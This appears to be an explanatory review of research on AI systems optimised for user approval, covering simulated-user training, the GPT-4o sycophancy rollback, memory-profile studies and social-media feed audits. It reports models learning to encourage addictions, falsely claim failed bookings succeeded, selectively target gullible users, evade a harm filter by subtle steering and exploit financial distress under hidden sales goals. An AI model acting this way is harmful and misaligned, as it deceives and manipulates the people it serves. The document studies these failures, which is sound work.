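The recommenders in those simulations could only choose what to show people, but a language model can also win approval by flattering, encouraging or lying to them. Feedback is gameable when a system can win approval in ways like these that do not serve the person. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users to test whether the models would learn to exploit gameable feedback.

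### Four simulated services

Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developers had already trained to avoid harmful answers. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The model talked with simulated users, whose opening messages another language model had written.
2. A language model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers counted the top-scoring sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
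4. Training made the replies in the first group more likely and those in the second group less likely.

The next round began with the updated model. This training method needs only ratings of individual answers, such as the ones users give by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down, whereas standard reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on comparisons between answers to the same request.

| Setting | What the simulated user brings | What wins approval | What the model learned to do |
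|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A strong urge to gamble, drink, steal or the like | Support for the urge | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | A request for a flight, hotel, restaurant table or ticket; the booking tool always fails, but the user can't see this | No mention of the error | Claim success, talk the user out of the plan, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
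| Advice on risky actions | Doubts about whether to try something such as smoking or gambling | A good experience, which the simulation provides if the user goes ahead | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
| Politics | A question that reveals the user's own opinion | Agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

At first, every simulated user gave gameable feedback. Before training, the model behaved well in most cases, though it already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit wondered about taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to keep an eye on the inventory so nobody would notice.

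The booking and advice settings go wrong in different ways. When the model claims a booking that doesn't exist, the system records the customer as satisfied even though they have no ticket, so the record is false. In the advice setting, the model changes what the person does, and the person's high rating afterwards correctly reflects a good experience.

None of this required long-term planning, because the model had only one or two turns in each conversation. Training over as many as 10 turns was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm, so the experiment can't show what a model would learn over a longer horizon with a better training method.

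### Learning whom to manipulate

Many people who tell a chatbot about a gambling problem would prefer sound advice to encouragement to keep gambling. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users, most of whom rated good advice highly. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits, while treating everyone else appropriately.

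A model trained on user approval can earn more of it by treating users differently. Suppose that 2 users in 100 approve only of encouragement and the other 98 approve only of sound advice. A model that gives everyone sound advice pleases 98 users, and one that encourages everyone pleases 2. A model that can tell the two groups apart can please all 100 by giving each group what it approves of.

The model could tell gameable users from the others because each conversation began with notes about the user, much like an assistant's user profile. The notes on gameable users suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the notes on the others suggested that they made their own decisions. The researchers gave a version trained with 10% gameable users the same message twice, from a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days. When the notes described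 him as dependent on the chatbot, the model urged him to take some of the drug to get through the week. When they described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it suggested exercise and meditation.

Telling a model that someone is gullible may look like giving it the answer. In follow-up experiments, half the users were gameable and the researchers changed the clue:

- **Favourite colour.** The notes differed only in whether the user liked red or blue. The model learned to target the gameable group faster than it had with the notes about gullibility, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful.
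- **No notes, subtle differences in the message.** The model struggled to distinguish the groups from a single message but had no trouble after two turns.
- **Identical opening messages.** The model had to work out who was gameable from the conversation alone. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

Personalisation relies on the same kind of inference. An assistant can serve Ruth better if it learns that people who mention a heating course approve of detailed explanations. But if it learns that people who like red approve of being told to place another bet, it will tell them to do so. In both cases, a cue predicts which reply will win approval, but the ratings don't measure whether the reply was good for the person. Deleting the profile would not remove the problem, because the cue can come from the conversation.

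The researchers compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Attackers usually plant backdoors deliberately, but here training on ratings produced one without an attacker.

### Why safeguards and tests fell short

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to keep the benefits of user feedback without the harm. They first mixed examples of safe behaviour into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data with such examples.

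Filtering the highly rated conversations worked better. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, removed any that it classified as harmful. In the therapy and politics settings, this removed most of the blatant cases, but the trained model still learned some harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the trained model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to discourage people from booking instead, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed this even though its input showed the failed booking and its instructions were to treat hiding an error as deception. Variations on the filter, such as a written list of principles or a five-point harm scale, helped in some settings but not consistently.

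Standard tests also missed the problem. One sycophancy test checks whether a model agrees when a user suggests a wrong answer to a quiz question. Another checks whether it praises an argument or poem more when the user says they like it. A third measures offensive language. Training on gameable feedback often left these scores unchanged, and the scores matched those of the original model when 2% of users were gameable. The tests don't include someone with an addiction asking for permission to relapse, so they don't trigger the harmful behaviour. Adding safety data improved some of the scores without making the therapy model safer, so a developer who relied on them would have been falsely reassured.

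A judge model could find the blatant cases by reading conversations like those used in training. Outside auditors usually don't have such conversations, and the judge again had difficulty detecting subtle steering.

The researchers also asked a trained therapy model to write out its reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even in cases designed to rule out that justification. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, by analogy with people who construct arguments for what they already want to do. The written reasoning is weak evidence of intent, because it may not reflect how the model chose its answer.

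### Simulated users and real ones

Williams and colleagues told a language model to reward bad advice, described some users as gullible, and made the booking tool fail every time, so one could object that they built the weakness into the experiment. They accept that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, but reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it would. Targeting appeared even when only 2% of users were gameable, so their argument requires only that a small minority of real people sometimes reward harmful replies. The objection is also weaker in the booking setting, since anyone who can't see that a booking failed might thank the assistant for making it.

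Their response leaves open whether real ratings are clear enough for a model to identify that minority. The simulated users rated every reply on a ten-point scale, whereas real users rate very few replies, and for varying reasons. Williams and colleagues point to a study by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead real evaluators about whether answers were correct. Those evaluators were judging answers to factual and coding questions, where the stakes are much lower than with addiction.

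Training on user feedback also increased harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models. The largest of these has 27 billion adjustable weights, more than three times as many as the Llama model.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 newer models a hidden sales goal in their instructions instead of training them on approval. In one case, an airline customer who was very short of money had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. Without the goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When instructed to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

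Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the hidden goal; the exception, GPT-6.1-sol, did so in no more than 2.1% of replies. Twelve models used a customer's distress or money troubles to promote it. Across the nine open models, mentioning financial strain increased this kind of exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more than a matched message saying that money was no problem. Many recent models can therefore use what a person reveals to persuade them when instructed to sell. These results don't show whether training on approval would teach models to do so without that instruction.

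### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, having added users' ratings to the model's training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

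A small increase in the weight given to user ratings can make a flattering answer score higher than an honest one. Suppose the honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while the flattering one scores 6 and 9. The honest answer scores higher overall, 7.1 to 6.9, when ratings make up 30% of the total, but the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8, when they make up 40%.

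OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and the company did not publish separate tests of each change. The episode is consistent with the experiments by Williams and colleagues, but it can't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. That trial was unlikely to expose the model's sycophancy, because its measures included the same kind of ratings that had helped train the model. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the company released the update.

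OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder, however, reports that the team responsible for the model's behaviour did find it too sycophantic. It also reports that this version won the trial because users came back more often, and that managers approved it to prioritise engagement.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the model. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. The flattery was easy to notice because so many people received it. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. A version that manipulated only 2% of them could have affected 10 million people while seeming normal to everyone else.

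OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to give more weight to testers' impressions, and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release. It also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. As with clickbait, training for long-term satisfaction could discourage flattery that people soon tire of, but it could also reward an assistant for making people dependent on it.

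### How people rated disempowering conversations

Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined real ratings of conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their own value judgments, or lead them to act against their values. The study uses the term "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows whether the harm occurred. In one week of December 2025, an automated classifier examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300, distorted value judgments in 1 in 2,100, and distorted actions in 1 in 6,000.

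In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The pattern was consistent across topics, so higher ratings for personal conversations don't fully explain it.

Ratings varied more when there were signs that harm had actually occurred. People who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave higher ratings than average. Ratings were well below average when people appeared to have acted against their values, for instance by sending a partner a message that Claude had written and then regretting it. Part of that drop arises because the classifier often relied on expressions of regret to identify these cases. It would have missed someone who sent such a message and never returned to complain.

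The timing of a rating therefore matters. A person may approve of a message when Claude drafts it and regret it after sending it, but a thumbs-up given before sending records only the approval. Collecting the rating later may not help when the person has come to believe something false, because they may never discover the mistake.

These data have other limits. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and people who give ratings may differ from those who don't. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Claude also may not have been pushing anyone. Anthropic notes that users typically asked for verdicts and scripts and accepted them with little resistance, so a model could get these high ratings just by doing what they asked.

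Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers would favour disempowering replies, as users' ratings did. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to select the best. Selecting from more replies did not much change the share that were disempowering. The reward model did not favour these replies as strongly as the raw ratings would suggest, but it did not discourage them either. The grader that labelled the replies was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect.

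### What OpenAI and Anthropic say about engagement and approval

Three months after the rollback, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it does not judge success by time spent or clicks. It said it cared more about whether people accomplished what they came to do, and that less time in ChatGPT was often a good sign. The company had changed how it uses feedback and introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. It also said ChatGPT should help people think through questions such as whether to leave a partner, rather than answer for them.

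OpenAI still monitors whether people return each day, week or month, and treats return visits as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. According to The Decoder, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o did better on this kind of measure. A count of visits doesn't show whether people return because the assistant solves their problems or because it agrees with them.

OpenAI says its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, commits it to optimising replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This wording allows optimising for time on site that benefits the user, so the commitment depends on how OpenAI judges benefit.

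Anthropic says sycophancy has declined with each generation of its models, but reducing it further would not be enough, because people also hand over their judgment voluntarily. Its safeguards mostly examine single exchanges, and the company suggests studying patterns across a user's conversations instead. Sharma and colleagues propose including long-term effects on users in the reward, which would require a way to measure them.

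A model can also learn behavior that its developer's stated policy prohibits. When OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, its Model Spec already said that the assistant should not flatter users or always agree with them, as Fortune pointed out. The reward used in training still produced a model that did both.

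## Tests of how stored user profiles alter an assistant's answers

A user profile can change an assistant's answers even if the assistant was never trained on user approval. The profile may be wrong, for example if it says Ruth prefers detailed explanations when she likes short answers. It may also be right but badly used, for example if the assistant leaves out a safety warning because Ruth likes short answers. Editing the profile would fix the first problem but not the second, because in the second case the profile is already correct.

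### What ChatGPT had stored about 80 people

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from 80 regular users. The users had requested their data under the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, and donated it to the researchers.

ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without an explicit request. The researchers found requests by searching for phrases such as "remember" and "note that", so they would have missed an instruction like "from now on, keep it short". *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports almost the same share, 95% of 7,051 memory updates. OpenAI has since written that saved memories relied on "strong cues", such as an instruction to remember a trip, but these studies suggest that explicit instructions were rare.

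About 52% of the entries held psychological information, such as what the person wanted, felt or believed. Nearly three-quarters of these recorded desires, a category that includes preferences and goals. About 28% of all entries contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7% contained especially sensitive kinds, most often about health. Under OpenAI's policy, ChatGPT was not supposed to store sensitive details unless the user asked. A language model assigned these labels, and it agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on personal data, so the 28% and 7% figures are approximate.

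Dash and colleagues conclude that most memory entries accurately reflected what users had said. On average, 84% of the words in an entry also appeared in the user's chats or earlier memories. But an entry can share a user's words and still be inaccurate. When one person asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana", which may not be true. So the researchers also had a language model judge each entry against the user's history. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some entries in the last group came from uploaded files that the judge could not see, so they may have been correct.

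The audit covered entries that ChatGPT saved one at a time during conversations. Its percentages may not apply to the summaries that ChatGPT has written since the 2026 redesign, which Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* describes.

### Whether a profile makes an assistant more agreeable

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested how models use information about a real person. For two weeks, 38 students in the United States used a chatbot for their ordinary questions, sending 90 messages each on average. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten cases, the forum's readers had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. The researchers counted a model's answer as agreement sycophancy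 if it didn't suggest any fault.

Each model answered with no context, with a student's full chat history, or with a condensed profile that a language model wrote from that history. The table shows changes in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with full chat history | Change with condensed profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
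| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it summarised. However, the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information about the student. Commercial memory features may also build and use profiles differently.

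Some models became more agreeable even when the context had nothing to do with the user. The researchers replaced each student's history with an equally long set of unrelated conversations about facts and writing tasks. Agreement sycophancy rose by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 for GPT-4.1 Mini. A student's interests and coursework have little bearing on whether the person in a dilemma behaved badly, so the changes in the table are evidence that the models used the profiles poorly, whether or not the profiles were accurate.

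Jain and colleagues separately measured perspective sycophancy, the tendency to present information from the user's point of view. The students read explanations of ten political topics that models wrote with and without their chat history, and rated how closely each matched their views. Adding the history made no significant difference overall. But when a model could infer a student's politics very accurately, the ratings were a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale than when it could not infer them at all. A more accurate preference model could therefore make this bias worse.

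Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, measured the tone of an answer separately from the position it takes. They tested nine models on five datasets, using 500 invented users described by traits such as age, job and personality. A judge model compared each answer written with a user description to one written without it. If the description made no difference, the judge would pick each kind of answer about half the time.

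Personalised answers were usually warmer. The judge found them more emotionally validating in 66% of comparisons on personal advice and 64% on moral dilemmas. Their positions did not always move towards the user's:

- **Personal advice.** The models became more independent. The personalised answer was the more accepting of the user's way of framing the problem in only 27% of comparisons. Models often used the person's traits to suggest a different explanation of the problem.
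- **Moral dilemmas.** Personalisation made no consistent difference to how much blame the models gave the user.
- **Debates.** The personalised answer was more open to the user's position in 70% of comparisons.
- **Factual questions.** Personalisation did not systematically make the models more likely to give in to a user's wrong answer.

In longer debates, the researchers had one model defend a position against ten rounds of objections. Telling the model about its opponent did not significantly increase how often it abandoned its position, but it did so more often when the opponent's arguments drew on personal experience.

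Kelley and Riedl's result for moral dilemmas seems to conflict with that of Jain and colleagues, who used posts from the same forum. The two results are compatible if the instruction to personalise caused much of the increase that Jain and colleagues saw, because Kelley and Riedl did not tell the models to use the description. The two studies also tested mostly different models.

If Ruth is nervous about an exam on her heating course, a gentler explanation of compressors may suit her. This changes the style of the assistant's response, whereas telling her that a wrong answer is right would change the substance.

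### Notes that keep the mistake and lose the correction

A stored profile can itself cause problems, even if every sentence in it is true. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep, which extract short notes from conversations and supply them to a model later. They used language models to write conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief about science or medicine, or a moral rule that could excuse a bad action. After each conversation, a model answered a related multiple-choice question.

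In one example, a user says that 115 degrees is the realistic maximum for bending a knee, and the assistant calls this sensible. The memory system stores "User thinks 115° is the maximum range for knee flexion". When the model is later asked for the normal range, it chooses 0–115 degrees instead of the correct 0–135.

The test measured how often a model switched to the answer that matched the user's mistake, on questions it had answered correctly without context.

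| What the model read | GPT-5.2, science and medicine | GPT-5.2, moral questions | Claude Sonnet 4.6, moral questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 4.9% | 6.1% | 1.6% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 7.8% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 6.4% | 34.6% | 22.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 7.4% | 17.1% | 15.9% |

The effect was much larger on moral questions than on scientific ones. With Mem0's notes, GPT-5.2 answered only 56% of the moral questions correctly; guessing between the two options would give 50%. These questions came from crowd-written stories, so "correct" means agreeing with the writers about which action was wrong.

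Bensal and colleagues attribute much of the problem to what the notes leave out. Mem0 and MemOS take their notes mainly from the user's messages. Suppose Ruth writes that heat pumps stop working below freezing, and the assistant explains that they don't. Such a system might store "Ruth believes that heat pumps stop working below freezing". The note accurately records what she said but omits the correction, so a model that reads it later may advise her as if she were right.

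To test this explanation, the researchers varied the assistant's replies in the original conversations. On moral questions, Mem0's rate was 43.7% when the assistant had supported the user's mistake and 42.1% when it had objected. The objections made almost no difference because Mem0 rarely recorded them. The rate for Zep, which keeps more of the assistant's replies, fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user accepted the correction, Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9% because the retraction was in the user's words.

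When the researchers replaced the notes with summaries of various lengths, shorter summaries did not produce significantly more sycophancy than longer ones. They then tested two repairs to Mem0's records. One made the system treat the assistant's messages as worth recording, which cut the sycophancy rate on moral questions from 41.0% to 20.3%. The other replaced the notes with a summary of what both sides had said, which cut the rate to 12.8%. Neither repair reduced accuracy on a separate test of remembering facts from long conversations.

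In another test, the researchers left the notes unchanged but warned the model that they might contain opinions or misconceptions. This lowered the rate to 26.5%, so part of the problem was that the model had treated a user's belief as a fact. Better records lowered the rate more, and the warning slightly reduced accuracy on the memory test. Even with the summary, the rate was about twice the 6.1% for GPT-5.2 when it read the full conversation.

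### Claims that an agent saves and later trusts

Some personal agents decide what to write in their notes. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, studied what they call persistent sycophancy, in which an agent saves a user's claim and relies on it in a later conversation. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) points out that memory can bring back a belief without the user repeating it.

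In one of Mao and colleagues' test cases, the user is a home-organising consultant. In the first conversation, which has five messages, the user mixes remarks about label tape and family history with claims that decluttering erases personal history, that people should catalogue and store every item using a method called "Sentimental Archiving", and that throwing things away is never right for a cluttered room. The agent writes in its user profile that the user prefers this method.

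The second conversation starts with no record of the first except the agent's notes. The user asks for the opening of a guide for new clients on tackling a cluttered room, and does not mention Sentimental Archiving. The agent reads its profile of the user and tells the clients to catalogue every item using that method. Professionals generally recommend sorting things and discarding some, so the clients get poor advice.

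The note in this example accurately records that the user prefers the method, but the agent misused it by presenting one person's preference as advice for others. Other notes were themselves distorted. In 38.8% of the runs, the agent gave the claim more authority than the user had given it, for instance by recording a passing opinion as part of the user's background or as a standing procedure. In 25.0%, the note did not attribute the claim to the user, so it read like an established fact.

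The researchers tested 16 models in two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. Later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs when the agent had saved it and 35.6% when it had not, a difference of 32.5 points. The agents chose what to save, so they may have saved claims they were already more likely to rely on. But when the researchers compared runs of the same task, the difference was still 28.4 points, so differences between the claims explain little of it.

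Newer models were less susceptible. In Hermes-Agent, the overall failure rate fell from 70.8% with GPT-5.5 to 15.2% with GPT-6-Sol. The latest models from four developers still relied on a claim more often when they had saved it (40.8% of runs) than when they had not (16.8%).

How the user presented a claim affected whether an agent saved it. Hermes-Agent saved 23% of claims when users presented them as personal opinions and 74% when users presented the same claims as notes to themselves. Saved claims also affected answers to later questions in other domains, where the failure rate was 43.4% with a saved claim and 17.8% without one.

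Mao and colleagues tested several remedies on one model, MiniMax-M3. The figures below are for Hermes-Agent when the later questions were on the same subject as the claim.

| Remedy after the agent has saved its notes | Later answers that relied on the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 36.3% |
| The user takes the claim back in conversation | 33.6% |
| The user asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% |
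| The agent is told to treat every note as unverified | 27.8% |

Taking the claim back helped much less here than in Bensal and colleagues' experiment. In that experiment, the user accepted the correction before the system wrote its notes, so the notes could include it, whereas here the agent had already saved the claim. A strong instruction against saving, given before the agent wrote anything, worked about as well as asking it to edit its notes afterwards. But about three-quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes after two requests to edit them, so users can't assume that the agent has deleted something just because they asked.

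### True preferences in the wrong place

Even an accurate, complete profile contains many preferences that are irrelevant to the current request. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to help them sleep. An assistant that applies the stored preference may recommend fast tracks that keep them awake.

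The researchers showed four models a request and a stored preference, and asked whether the preference should determine the answer, contribute to it or play no part. When it should have played no part, people recognised this 86% of the time and the models between 6% and 38% of the time, even though the models were instructed to consider whether the preference applied. The models were often much better at using relevant preferences. GPT-4.1, for example, was right 96% of the time when a preference should have determined the answer.

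Requests with several stored preferences were harder. People classified every preference correctly in 73% of cases, while no model did so in more than 6%. Feng and colleagues argue that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but their evidence is thin because the smallest of the four models had the lowest score. The newest model tested was GPT-5, so current models may do better.

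Their proposed remedy is to consider how the person would have phrased the request if they had wanted the preference to apply. Someone who wanted fast, rhythmic music at bedtime would probably have said so, so a plain request for sleep music is evidence that the assistant should ignore the preference. The method combines this evidence with an estimate of what the person is likely to want, given the full profile. It corrected about 80% of a set of known failures from a commercial assistant. On the researchers' own harder test, it used every preference correctly in 24% of cases, compared with 7% for the best alternative.

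In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) controlled the contents of the user profiles they gave to 13 models, so errors in the profiles can't explain the results. Models mentioned a person's job or feelings when answering unrelated questions, and their accuracy on standard maths and knowledge questions fell by up to 4.3 percentage points.

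Other effects were harder for a user to notice. The researchers compiled possible answers to 100 requests for advice and identified which ones would be useful to each person. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87% of the useful answers with no information about the person, and 34% with their profile. On questions that called for a neutral answer, the models tended to favour the preference stated in the profile. When the researchers reversed that preference, 94.8% of the models' answers switched sides.

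Wang and colleagues then asked the models to consider, before answering, whether they needed the profile. This mostly stopped the irrelevant remarks. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding them rose from 16 to 91 out of 100, but the share of useful options it mentioned rose only from 31% to 39%. GPT-5.4-mini's score for resisting sycophancy rose from 20 to 48, still far below the 99.5 it scored without a profile.

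Not every change the researchers measured is harmful. They point out that adapting to someone's mood may be welcome in a conversation about mental health but out of place in an answer about facts. A shorter list of options may also be easier to use. But an assistant that stops mentioning Ruth's course can still leave out a heating system that would suit her, and she couldn't tell from the answer.

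## Platform studies of whether behaviour reveals what people want

A user can read a written profile of their preferences and say whether it is right, but a recommender that works from clicks doesn't produce one. Researchers can instead record what a platform selects based on people's behaviour, then ask the same people whether they want it. If they often say no, their behaviour is a poor guide to what they want. Such a gap doesn't show that the platform changed their preferences, since it could have existed when they joined.

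### An audit of Twitter's feed

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, made this comparison with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Twitter ranked tweets by how likely each person was to engage with them, for example by replying, retweeting or lingering. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed while hiding them. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

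People could take part up to four times. According to the supplement to an earlier version, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), this produced 1,730 pairs of feeds, and the two feeds in each pair shared an average of 2.35 tweets.

Someone's ranked feed might show angry posts simply because they follow angry accounts. Comparing it with the same person's chronological feed largely rules out that explanation, although over the years the ranked feed also influences whom people follow. The table expresses each difference as a number of standard deviations, a measure of how much participants' average scores varied in the chronological feed.

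| Outcome | Ranked feed minus chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the opposing political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

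Overall, people wanted the algorithm's selections slightly more than the chronological ones, so their behaviour revealed something about what they wanted. But they wanted its political selections less. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed, so a company that judged the feed by time spent would not have noticed their dissatisfaction with the political selections.

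Participants reported feeling worse about their opponents immediately after reading individual tweets, which doesn't show that the change lasted. They were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. A person who stops to consider 20 tweets one by one may also judge them differently from someone scrolling past.

### The cost of ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. They gave each tweet 1 point if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's.

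Almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Readers saw fewer hostile tweets about their own side but about as many about the other side. Ranking by stated preference could therefore reinforce what people already believe.

The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and Twitter's algorithm had picked roughly half of them. People might welcome polite tweets from opponents if a larger pool contained more of them. Many tweets also tied because there were only three possible scores. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility instead of at random, the feed contained much less hostility without increasing exposure to the reader's own side. This part of the study was exploratory, and nobody used the resulting feeds.

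A person can also say yes to one tweet without giving up another, so they can ask for more of everything. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) avoids this by giving young adults a fixed number of coins to divide among types of post. It records a gap when someone engages with low-quality news during a one-minute scroll despite giving it at most a tenth of their ideal feed.

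### Replies as a misleading signal

A newer study of the same platform, now called X, compares feeds with people's general values, such as tradition or caring for others. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected the feeds of 715 American users in autumn 2024 and used a language model to label the values each post expressed. The values people said they held had an average correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, and a correlation of −0.15 with those the algorithm promoted.

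The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a second sample, the figure for Republicans was slightly positive, so the evidence of a mismatch is firm only for Democrats.

Replies may explain part of it. The posts people liked or reposted tended to fit their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, perhaps because people often reply to disagree. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If someone argues with a post, a system with those weights may show them more posts that they are likely to argue with.

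Epstein and colleagues have not tested this explanation causally. They recorded only 961 likes, reposts and replies with labelled values, from 149 people, and replies made up just 6.8% of engagement. General values are also an imperfect measure of what people want to read, because someone who values caring for others may still want news about crime.

### Why more engagement can mean less value

Users' behaviour can mislead even a platform that aims only to make them happy. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a person as having an impulsive side and a considered side, and treats the considered side's preferences as the person's real ones. If an item appeals to the impulsive side, the person goes straight on to the next. If it doesn't, the considered side decides whether to stay.

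The model uses four numbers. While the considered side is still interested, each item is worth v on average. The time it takes would be worth W if spent elsewhere. After each item, the considered side wants to continue with probability q. The impulsive side wants to continue with probability p, which the researchers call "moreishness". For a person who visits:

expected value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

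expected length of a visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula describes the part of the visit the person wants, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. The second term describes the items they consume after they would rather have stopped, each of which wastes W. The considered side can foresee this waste, so the person stays away if the expected value is negative.

Suppose that v is 2 and W is 1.

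| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Value of visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds considered interest longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.8 | 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Even more moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | None, because the person stays away | 0 |

Two of these feeds produce visits of ten items, but one visit is worth 10 to the person and the other is worth nothing. A platform that measures only visit length can't distinguish the two feeds, and neither can an experiment that compares them by visit length. If engineers keep making the content more moreish, visits lengthen until the person suddenly stops visiting.

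Moreish content is not always bad, because tempting items may also be better. If v rises from 2 to 2 + p as moreishness increases, visits are most valuable when they last about 6 items. The longest visits last between 14 and 15 items, and their value has again fallen to zero.

Return visits tell us more about what people want than long visits do, because a person's considered side decides whether to come back. But in this model people return whenever a visit is worth anything at all, so a high return rate doesn't mean the feed is close to the best it could be.

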